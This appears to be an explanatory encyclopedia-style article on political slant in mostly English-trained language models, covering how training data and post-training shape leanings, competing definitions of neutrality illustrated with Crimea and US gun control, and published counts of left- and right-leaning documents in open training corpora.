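# Political neutrality in language models trained mainly on English text

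## How a language model comes to have political leanings

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, called the corpus, and then train it to behave like a helpful assistant. For most leading models the corpus is mostly English, even though the assistant answers in dozens of languages.

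People ask language models about abortion, immigration and the war in Ukraine, and the answers sometimes favor one side. Researchers call this slant when one side of a dispute regularly gets a friendlier position, tone or emphasis, or more help. They mainly study how much of the politics of its training text a model absorbs, what would count as a neutral answer, and whether a model that treats both sides alike on taxes also does so on abortion or a border war.

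### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the start of a passage, a model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software runs through the corpus and compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The standard measure of error, the loss, is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

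where xᵢ is the i-th token, N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to that token in view of everything before it. The loss is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. After each batch of text the software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to bring the loss down a little. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented Swiss model, describes a run of 15 trillion tokens. Its variant of the formula skips about 2% of them, so that the model memorises fewer passages word for word.

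A language model is trained to predict the text in its corpus, whether or not that text is true. Suppose two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, both claim a valley, and the corpus holds 90 English articles written from Norland's viewpoint and 10 from Sudland's. Each article contains the words "the valley belongs to", followed by the name of the country it favors. If the model gives "Norland" the probability p, its average loss on that word is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.9. The best-fitted model therefore completes the sentence with "Norland" nine times in ten. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model answers "Norland" every time, and the minority view never appears in the output. Training affects wording in the same way, such as whether Norland's army "liberated" or "occupied" the valley, and also emphasis, such as which massacre is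 mentioned first.

The count of 90 articles reflects who publishes in English, how much they publish, and how often others copy them. It doesn't settle who owns the valley, since a treaty in an archive might favour Sudland. It also doesn't measure public opinion, because most people in the valley might side with Sudland but write about it in their own language, or not write at all.

A real model is more complicated because its predictions depend on context. If a passage opens in the style of a Sudland newspaper, "Sudland" becomes the more likely ending. The model can therefore produce either account, and its slant depends on which one it gives when a user asks a plain question. Because it can already produce both, later training can shift its answers without teaching it anything new about the valley.

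### From web crawl to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code behind every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a good guide to how a language model is trained. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam, adult content, pages of the wrong length and documents with no English text, leaving about 39 billion documents. The team then deleted exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion.

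These steps can change the political balance, though nobody designed them with politics in mind. If 60 of the 90 Norland articles are reprints of one wire story, removing the copies turns 90 against 10 into 31 against 10. Selecting pages for quality can then shift the balance back toward Norland. The Olmo team sorted its pages into 24 topics, one of them "Politics", scored each page for quality, raised the share of science and software, and repeated the pages with the best scores. In one illustration, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% are removed. If Sudland's ten articles are clumsy blog posts, they may all be removed. There is some basis for this worry in domestic politics too. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and left-leaning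 ones more often from established news outlets.

Permissions and safety filters also change the mix of training text. The developers of Apertus removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, which was roughly 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the rest. In each of nine languages, they also removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores, using classifiers that look for racial, sexual and religious bias, among other things. A filter like that could remove more from one side of an argument about immigration than from the other. Opt-outs are a different concern because producers of high-quality writing are making it harder to get, while governments give theirs away free, as Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models*.

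Pretraining on the remaining text produces a base model. For Olmo 3, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and more than 90% of all the computing. A shorter run followed, using 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A base model mainly continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Pretraining is the main opportunity for any slant in the corpus to enter the model, and Ceron and colleagues found political leanings already present in base models.

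The training after this, known as post-training, is much smaller. For the larger Olmo 3 model it took about nine days, compared with 47 for the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests with good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so it learns from the examples whether to answer a question on gun control by giving an opinion, setting out two positions or declining. The people or models that write the examples can therefore add a political slant or reduce an existing one.

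The next stage is preference training. Developers supply pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better by human or AI raters, and train the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. If the raters favour answers they agree with, the model drifts toward their politics. Instructions that reward balance move it toward balance, or at least toward what the raters consider balanced.

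In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Much of the scoring for Olmo 3 checks whether a mathematical result is right or a program runs, so political views have little effect on it. But the team also applied the method to general chat, where scoring requires some view of what a good answer is, and political views can affect that judgement. A developer can deliberately use the scoring to reward equal treatment of opposing requests.

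The system prompt, a block of instructions that the company running an assistant places before the conversation, also influences a model's political leanings after training, without changing its parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks conflicting instructions by source, with system first, followed by developer, user, assistant and tools. A system prompt can tell the model to present both sides of contested issues or give it a partisan instruction, and changes take effect immediately. Waight and colleagues cite a case in which xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot toward a particular political topic.

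The other influence is web search. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no training text from after June 2024, but they can use a browsing tool, and their answers can depend more on the pages they find than on the corpus. The search terms, the language of the search and the ranking of results can then all affect the answer. Putting tools last in the order of authority doesn't remove this influence, because that order resolves conflicts between instructions and doesn't determine which of two newspapers to rely on.

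### How English the corpora are

Few developers publish the mix of languages in their training text. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having base models generate 100,000 sequences each without a prompt, then identifying the language of each sequence. This gives an estimate because text generated without a prompt resembles the training text.

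| Text | English | Largest other language | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% | Direct count |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 89.7% | Russian, German and French, 0.2% each | Meta's own figures |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% | Estimate |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% | Estimate |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% | Estimate |

The estimates are rough. Takase and Honda tested the method on Llama 2, and the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with Meta's figures (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a matching ranking does not prove that each percentage is right, and the estimates come from small members of each model family. Still, the gap between the web and the models' training data is far too wide for such errors to explain. Even for Qwen 3, which a Chinese company developed, the estimated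 share of English is nearly three quarters.

OpenAI describes the training text of gpt-oss as "mostly English". Apertus's developers set out to serve as many languages as possible and included 1,811, but only about 40% of its training text is in languages other than English. English is also overrepresented on the web itself. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers.

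### Answering in other languages

A model trained on text that is nine-tenths English can still write decent French, because fluency takes far less text than knowledge does. Researchers disagree somewhat about what happens inside the model when it does this. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) uses the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state partway through its computation into the word that state is closest to. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its internal states before "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Small grammatical words mostly did not appear in English first. In Mandarin output, the share of words that did ranged from 41% in Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four models studied.

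*LinguaMap* (2026) reviews several other studies with similar results. But internal states that look English might instead represent concepts shared across languages that happen to be closest to English. Anthropic found features in its Claude model that are shared by English, French and Chinese, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared structures form even in models trained without English or any other dominant language.

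Some of what a model learns in one language seems to carry over to others, and how much carries over matters for its politics. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that received further training on Persian text from which researchers had removed every mention of certain people and things. Asked in Persian about facts it could have learned only in English, the model scored 39.9 out of 100 for transfer. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that increasing a model's size from 360 million to 7 billion parameters left most of the gap in knowledge between languages, though leading commercial models are far larger.

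A model asked in Sudlandish about the valley would draw partly on the 90 English articles and partly on the Sudlandish text in its corpus. If there is little Sudlandish text, or if a government wrote much of it, the answer may differ from the English one in ways that are hard to predict from the English share alone.

### Disputes within countries and between them

People within a country disagree about issues such as abortion, taxation and gun control, and researchers usually place their positions on a line from left to right. Ceron and colleagues call that line a simplification, but it works tolerably well for American or British politics. The left and the right both write a great deal in English, so an English corpus contains each side's case in its own words. The model's slant then depends on how much of the text comes from each side and on post-training.

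Disputes between states are different because the parties often write in different languages. An English corpus may contain one government's case at length and the other's mainly in foreign reporters' summaries. The prevailing international narrative, meaning the account that dominates international news and official statements in English, may be correct, but the example of the invented valley shows that its dominance doesn't prove it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media outlets supply only 0.2 to 0.4% of pages in FineWeb, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, although their share of the pages about any one government could be much higher.

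A conservative and a progressive newspaper can disagree about taxes and still print the same account of a foreign war. A model trained on both might therefore treat left and right evenly but favour one state over another. A good neutrality score on domestic issues is weak evidence of neutrality on Ukraine or Taiwan, so researchers have to test domestic and foreign issues separately.

### Measuring a leaning

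Where researchers can read a model's probabilities directly, they often report log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. For the valley, that ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, so the log-odds are about 2.2 in favour of Norland. The reverse preference would give −2.2, and no preference would give 0.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the loss, so for a single token it equals one divided by the token's probability, or about 1.1 for "Norland" and 10 for "Sudland". Researchers can check which of two statements that take opposite sides has the lower perplexity. The statements need to match closely in every other respect, because common words and familiar phrasing also lower perplexity.

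Many commercial assistants return only text, and a study may collect tens of thousands of answers, so researchers often use a model judge, a second language model that scores the answers according to written instructions. A model judge is cheap and fast, but it makes errors, and these can favour one political side. Ceron and colleagues compared human labels with those of a model in a similar role, which sorted news articles into left, right and neutral. The model correctly identified about two thirds of the left-leaning articles and about two thirds of the right-leaning ones. But it labelled 5.6% of right-leaning articles as left and only 1.4% of left-leaning articles as right, and it labelled neutral articles as left (14.1%) more often than as right (5.5%). A judge with these error rates would report a lean to the left in a balanced set of articles.

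## What neutrality could mean, and whether it is possible

Any claim that a model leans left or toward Moscow assumes some idea of what a neutral model would look like. Developers, researchers and governments use at least seven such ideas. On hard questions, an answer can satisfy one of them and violate another. These conflicts are easy to miss because on easy questions the same answer can satisfy every idea.

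### Seven definitions

The simplest idea is that a neutral model takes no position. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has trained its models to show, including discussing abortion rights or gun control without "expressing personal opinions or taking sides". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, calls for the same restraint on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal. It makes an exception for genocide and slavery, which the model should call wrong.

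Taking no position is different from refusing to answer. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) distinguish refusal, where the model gives no answer, from avoidance, where it gives a related answer that misses the point. Asked what share of the budget should go to schools, a model avoiding the question might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. OpenAI rejects both, and its 2025 Model Spec describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda".

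Another definition is equal treatment of matching requests. Anthropic wants Claude to give opposing viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", so an essay it writes defending Republican healthcare policy should be as good as one defending Democratic policy. Fisher and colleagues have a related standard, uniform neutrality, under which a model should give about the same answer to a request even if background information, such as the user's location, changes. A voter in a conservative state who asks where to register should get the same help as one in a liberal state.

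In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. A person passes Caplan's test by stating an opposing view so well that people who hold it think the speaker is one of them. Anthropic's version is milder, since Claude only has to describe each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". A model could pass such a test and still say which side is right.

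Neutrality could also mean giving each view space in proportion to how many people hold it, or in proportion to the evidence for it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec combines the two by telling the model to allocate attention to views "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", but these criteria can conflict. If 60% of a population believes something that nearly every specialist rejects, the belief gets more space under the first criterion than under the second. For factual questions, the Spec resolves this by emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. It has no such rule for questions that mix facts and values, as most political questions do.

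Another definition is that an answer is neutral if people on every side of the dispute judge it fair. Anthropic says it wants Claude "to be seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". Testing for this kind of neutrality requires panels of readers with known political views.

Under the last and most mechanical definition, a model is neutral between two parties if it gives their texts equal probability, so that the log-odds are 0. In the example of the invented valley, the model would have to complete the sentence with "Norland" half the time, regardless of what is in the 90 articles. Researchers measure this when they compare models before and after post-training. The measure is easy to compute, but it does not distinguish a genuine treaty from a forged one.

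### Crimea and gun control

Russia took control of Crimea in early 2014 and annexed it that March after a referendum. Russia's government says residents exercised their right to self-determination. Ukraine's government says the vote took place under military occupation and violated the Ukrainian constitution. The word "annexed" is itself disputed, because Russian officials call it "reunification".

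Gun control is a dispute within one country. Americans disagree about whether stricter gun laws would save lives, and about how far legislatures can restrict guns under the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects a right to bear arms.

| Definition | "Which country does Crimea belong to?" | "Should the US have stricter gun laws?" |
|---|---|---|
| No position | Report both claims and who controls the peninsula | Report both cases without a verdict |
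| Equal treatment | Write equally good briefs for Kyiv and Moscow on request | Write equally good essays for and against on request |
| Ideological Turing test | State each government's case in terms it would accept | State each movement's case in terms it would accept |
| Public opinion | Depends on which public counts | Depends on the public and on the law in question |
| Evidence | Ukraine, under international law | Report the findings on deaths; the question of rights stays open |
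| Fair to all readers | Probably no wording succeeds | A careful summary may succeed |
| Equal probability | "Ukraine" and "Russia" half the time each | "Yes" and "no" half the time each |

The definitions differ most on Crimea. International law forbids states from acquiring territory by force, and most international lawyers conclude that Crimea is still Ukrainian. A model that weighs evidence should therefore say so, while one with log-odds of 0 would answer "Russia" half the time. A 50–50 split on gun control is merely odd, because no treaty or court ruling settles whether a country should have stricter laws.

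Evidence still settles part of the gun question. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that reviews studies of gun policy, finds good evidence about a few laws, such as those on storing guns safely around children, and weak evidence about many others. A model could report this accurately and leave the user to decide how to weigh a right to own guns against lives saved.

Taking no position works less well for Crimea than for gun control. A user may ask for the weather in Yalta, help with a shipping form or a caption for a map, and the model then has to write "Ukraine", "Russia" or a clumsy phrase that names both. Questions about gun control rarely require that kind of choice. A neutral summary is also less likely to satisfy both sides on Crimea. An American who owns guns and one who wants to ban them might both accept a summary that endorses neither view. But to many Ukrainians, "both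 countries claim Crimea" presents a crime as an open question, and to the Russian government it casts doubt on whether Crimea belongs to Russia.

Two of the definitions, equal treatment and the ideological Turing test, hardly conflict with the others. They apply mostly when someone asks a model for one side's argument, and much less when someone asks it a plain question. A model could write an excellent brief for each side, describe both governments' views accurately, and still tell a user who asks that Ukraine has the better legal case.

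### Whose opinion counts

Weighting views by public opinion requires choosing a public. For American gun laws, the obvious choice is American voters, since they live under the laws. Even then, a model that follows the public would lean toward gun control on some questions and against it on others. For years, polls have found that close to nine in ten American adults favour background checks on gun buyers, while roughly a quarter or fewer would ban handguns. Counting the world's population instead would probably shift the balance toward restriction, because most countries regulate civilian guns more strictly than the United States does.

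For Crimea there are three candidates, and none of them works well.

The first is the public of a single country. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, has repeatedly found that more than 80% of Russians support the annexation. Most Ukrainians reject it, so a model that followed each user's own public would give Russians and Ukrainians opposite answers, which violates uniform neutrality. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar approach, "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors the individual user's bias, and they warn that it may reinforce what the user already believes.

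Judging neutrality against the opinions of the world's population would be fairer in principle, but nobody has polled the world on issues such as the status of Crimea. Training text is a poor substitute for such a poll because so much of it is in English.

Another option is to weight views by the votes of United Nations member states. In March 2014 the General Assembly passed Resolution 68/262, which affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and declared that the referendum in Crimea had no validity. The vote was 100 in favour and 11 against, with 58 abstentions and 24 states not voting. Ukraine's position had 90% of the votes for or against, but the support of 52% of the 193 members. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's population, both abstained. A model using this method could give Ukraine's account nine tenths of the space or about half, depending on how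 it treats abstentions. The votes were also cast by governments, some of which do not consult their citizens.

The dispute over Crimea is about whether the relevant people are the residents of Crimea or all the citizens of Ukraine, so choosing which group's opinions to count already decides much of the argument. A general rule that the people who live under a decision are the ones who count therefore fails for Crimea, though it works for American gun laws.

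### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Part of their case is philosophical. They argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not every political view shares. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderation is also a political position. Doing nothing favours the stronger side, including in conflicts between nations. Nobody could confirm that a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

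Their remaining arguments are technical. Training text and human ratings carry political views into the model. Models also produce text partly at random, so one that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a lopsided answer.

The point about moderates is correct, and it rules out defining neutrality as a middle position. For example, many people on both sides oppose requiring background checks while leaving handguns legal. But the point does not rule out defining neutrality as equal treatment, which compares two answers with each other regardless of where either falls on the political spectrum.

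The argument about inaction is a strong objection to refusal, because a user who gets no answer will fall back on whatever account is most available. Which side is stronger depends on the setting. Russia is stronger on the ground in Crimea, while Ukraine's account is stronger in English-language news and Russia's is stronger on Russian television. A refusal might therefore help Ukraine's case with a reader in Ohio and Russia's with a reader in Omsk. Refusal still isn't neutral, but the direction of its bias is hard to predict.

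The argument about verification would also rule out checking referees for bias, since nobody can see into a referee's mind. Yet a football league can check whether a referee penalises the same foul by both teams, and researchers can likewise compare a model's answers without knowing anyone's intentions. The technical arguments show that neutrality is difficult to build, and Fisher and colleagues themselves describe complete removal of bias as an unsolved research problem. Random variation is an even weaker objection. If slant is a systematic tendency, an occasional lopsided answer isn't slant, although it may mislead the person who receives it.

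The point about values still holds, because a model that presents every side has already adopted the position of people who think every side should be presented. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the reply that certain kinds of neutrality may be possible for anyone who accepts that they rest on tolerance. This makes their conclusion narrower than their paper's title. No model can be neutral toward all views in every sense at once, but a model could come close to meeting a particular definition of neutrality.

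"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and proposes eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refusal, avoidance, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling a biased answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality, and publishing the system's known biases. The last applies to the market, where many models with different biases could balance one another.

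The eight approximations of neutrality do not share a single target, although the word "approximation" suggests one. Uniform neutrality means giving every user the same answer, while reflective neutrality means varying the answer by user. Presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and giving them equal space can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues define market diversity as variance among models' answers above some threshold, which two propaganda models run by rival governments would meet.

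They also tested which of these approaches existing models took on a set of mainly American questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, presented several reasonable views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, whereas R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21%. A model judge assigned the labels, and people who checked small samples agreed with one another or with the labels about 75% of the time, so small differences mean little. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time. Whether that is too cautious or properly neutral depends on whether human rights count as a contested topic, and governments do contest some of them.

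### Neutrality as a product of culture

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) make the more radical argument that neutrality is "a culturally and ideologically defined concept", so a model that seems neutral in California may seem partisan in Riyadh. They draw on the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who doubted that any viewpoint stands outside ideology, and on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants rival views to compete openly.

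Their evidence is a comparison of 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The team selected 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history and asked each model to describe them in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported, using plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read each description and rated how its writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers also tagged the people with 61 labels for attitudes such as support for the European Union, so that they could average the ratings by political outlook.

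Western models gave relatively positive ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models rated people with pro-Russian or pro-Soviet tags more favourably. The gap was widest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

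Companies from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to people who stressed national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model leaned toward central planning and Alibaba's toward sustainability and disadvantaged groups. The researchers suggest that Baidu is serving its home market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad.

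A strength of the experiment is that it avoids asking models for their opinions directly, since few people give a chatbot a political questionnaire. But each model rated its own descriptions, so a difference between two models could come partly from how they rate texts rather than how they write them. Westerners, especially Americans, were overrepresented among the people described. The researchers did not try to identify causes, so "reflect the ideology of their creators" describes a pattern and doesn't show that any company intended it. The models are from 2024, and newer versions may behave differently.

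The pattern only partly supports the conclusion about neutrality. Differences between models' answers about Hong Kong do not prove that every description of it is equally slanted. Some descriptions omit a massacre or an election, and a reader from any culture can check for that. The results show that "neutral" cannot safely be defined as matching the answers of the leading American models. They also show how hard it would be to find judges whom everyone accepts, which is a serious problem for any definition that relies on readers.

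Buyl and colleagues recommend more openness about design choices. They also recommend rules against monopolies instead of rules requiring neutrality, because they fear governments would abuse neutrality rules. But having a variety of models helps only people who consult several, and most of the leading models learn from much the same English web. Buyl and colleagues also expect their findings to encourage governments to support home-grown models that reflect local views. Where the government controls the press, these models may reflect the government's views instead.

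### Bias as inconsistency

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, treat bias as inconsistent writing that systematically favours one side. By this standard, a model isn't biased merely for holding a view, such as that slavery is wrong. The paper argues that someone who dislikes all animals equally isn't biased against cats for saying "I hate cats". A model is biased if it writes a thorough critique of Christianity but fills the same critique of Islam with caveats, even when each answer looks defensible alone.

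They apply this by pairing subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asking for a positive and a negative case for each. Their standard has two parts because either one alone is easy to game. A model that hedges everything treats both sides alike but helps nobody, while one that adopts whatever framing the user supplies is very helpful, but each answer can manipulate the reader in the direction the user chose.

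The advantage of this definition over the others is that it doesn't require anyone to locate the centre of American politics or settle the truth about gun laws. But it can be hard to decide which cases are comparable. Islam and Christianity, for example, occupy different positions in the United States, and a critic could say that a minority religion deserves more careful wording. A model could also meet this definition and still mislead readers by treating unequal claims equally, for example by defending a flat Earth as vigorously as a round one.

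For disputes between states, consistency can mean applying one principle across several cases. Crimea's leaders cited as a precedent Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008 with the support of most Western governments. A model that stresses self-determination in Kosovo and territorial integrity in Crimea might be slanted toward the West, and one that does the reverse might be slanted toward Russia. Western governments reply that the cases differ, since Kosovo had suffered mass atrocities and no neighbour annexed it. A model, or its developer, therefore has to give a reason for treating the two cases differently, though comparing them doesn't settle who is right.

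### The official wordings

OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells models to take an objective point of view and present the strongest arguments for each position. Developers and users can override this default. For example, a developer can instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and the end user may never know. The Spec also says that adapting a product to a particular place should not override the Spec's more important principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception matters for territorial disputes, because Russian law treats Crimea as Russian and Ukrainian law treats it as Ukrainian.

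One example in the 2025 Spec concerns a government's account of its own history. When a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and mention Chinese censorship. An answer that dwells on the square's monuments counts as a violation. This is reasonable, but it requires the model to follow the evidence over a government's preferred account, and OpenAI gives no general rule for when to do that.

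OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. In October, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The update also adds a default on following relevant social norms. Norms about guns differ between Texas and Japan, and norms about Crimea differ between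 Kyiv and Moscow, so the effect of this default depends heavily on which norms are considered relevant.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests objectivity by checking for five behaviours a model should avoid: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing political questions without good reason. Selective coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and OpenAI doesn't say who decides which viewpoints are legitimate. It drew its topics from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. The company says early results show the same five forms of bias across regions. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle which accounts of a border war are legitimate. OpenAI has called the Spec "inherently underspecified".

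In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude to be factually accurate, use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a longer statement of values published in January 2026, sets similar defaults. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows a rule, but a model with good character might handle unforeseen disputes better.

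Anthropic's wording is hard to apply because it does not specify what counts as a "consensus". Anthropic does not say whether the UN vote on Crimea would amount to one, or whether lawyers should count for more than governments. Neutral terminology is no easier to identify, as the dispute over the word "annexed" shows. Anthropic acknowledges some of these difficulties, saying that its evaluation concentrated on current American politics and that no agreed definition of political bias exists.

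The US government has gone further. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 requires AI systems that federal agencies buy to show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", as Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports. The order defines truth-seeking as accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. It defines a neutral model as a nonpartisan tool that does not favour ideological dogmas, and its example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Critics can fairly question the order's own neutrality, since it names only its opponents' ideas as dogma. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and request documentation from vendors, but it set no passing score.

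Neither the order nor the guidance explains how a model should handle a dispute between states. On Crimea, truth-seeking would presumably mean following the legal evidence, while neutrality might mean reporting both claims. The order also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Slant from a mostly English corpus is usually unintentional, so a vendor could comply with that rule and still sell a model that repeats the prevailing international narrative on every foreign conflict.

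## Counting the political content of training text

Knowing what political content a corpus contains helps in studying how much of it a model absorbs. Most companies keep their training text private, so researchers study the few corpora that are public. The most detailed count, by Ceron and colleagues, has had three versions. The first, from September 2025, covered the training text of Olmo 2. A revision in April 2026 added the corpora behind two other open models, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The latest version switches to Olmo 3 and uses newer classifiers, which changed some of the results.

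### Sampling and sorting the documents

Olmo 2's main corpus, Dolma, takes up 22.4 terabytes, far too much to label in full, so the team used reservoir sampling. A program reads through the corpus once and fills a sample of fixed size, say 200,000 documents, with the first ones it reads. After that, it adds the i-th document with probability 200,000/i, replacing a random document in the sample. At the end, every document in the corpus is equally likely to be in the sample.

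The researchers left out computer code and text in other languages. They also sampled the example answers from supervised fine-tuning and Dolmino, the more heavily filtered text that Olmo 2 learned from late in pretraining, but kept all the English preference data. A version of Meta's Llama 3 then labelled each document left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covered both nonpolitical documents and political ones with no evident lean.

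| Olmo 2 training text | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (main pretraining) | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino (late pretraining) | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference data | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind Falcon 2, had the lowest ratio, at 2.3.

More than nine in ten documents have no detectable political leaning. When the team later sorted 30,000 neutral documents from several corpora by subject, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, and only 658 documents were mainly about government and elections. The fine-tuning examples contain little political content, but that content is the most lopsided. Its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is based on just 242 right-leaning documents. The ratio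 may also reflect the purpose of the data, since gender equality, inclusive education and limits on hate speech are among its most common political topics. An example that trains a model to avoid stereotypes could easily be labeled "left".

The classifier mislabels neutral news articles as left more often than right. At its error rates, a corpus of only neutral news would appear to contain 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, close to the 2.8 found in Dolma. These errors probably don't explain the whole imbalance, because most of Dolma isn't news and documents such as Python tutorials are hard to mistake for partisan writing, but the ratio alone is still weak evidence that Dolma leans left.

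The latest version provides better evidence. It combines two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and counts a document as left or right if one model labels it that way and the other labels it neutral. Gemma 4 errs in the opposite direction on the test articles, identifying only 50% of the left-leaning ones but 68% of the right-leaning ones. Even so, there are between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

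The researchers also counted documents from news outlets with known leanings, a check that doesn't depend on reading the documents. Among documents from left- or right-leaning outlets, 84.6% in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main corpus, and 85.9% in RefinedWeb came from left-leaning ones. But the outlets counted account for less than 2% of each corpus, and the list of outlets may be unbalanced, since the collection it came from holds 1,148 left-leaning articles and 627 right-leaning ones. In an earlier version of the check, which weighted the counts, the left-leaning share in the older Dolma was 59%. The leftward direction seems fairly secure, but the estimated size of the lean depends heavily on the method.

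### Newspapers on the left, blogs on the right

The mix of source websites also differs between left-leaning and right-leaning documents. In Dolma, established news outlets supplied 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 12% and 17%. The gap for news outlets is larger in Dolmino, where they supplied 14% of left-leaning documents and 1% of right-leaning ones.

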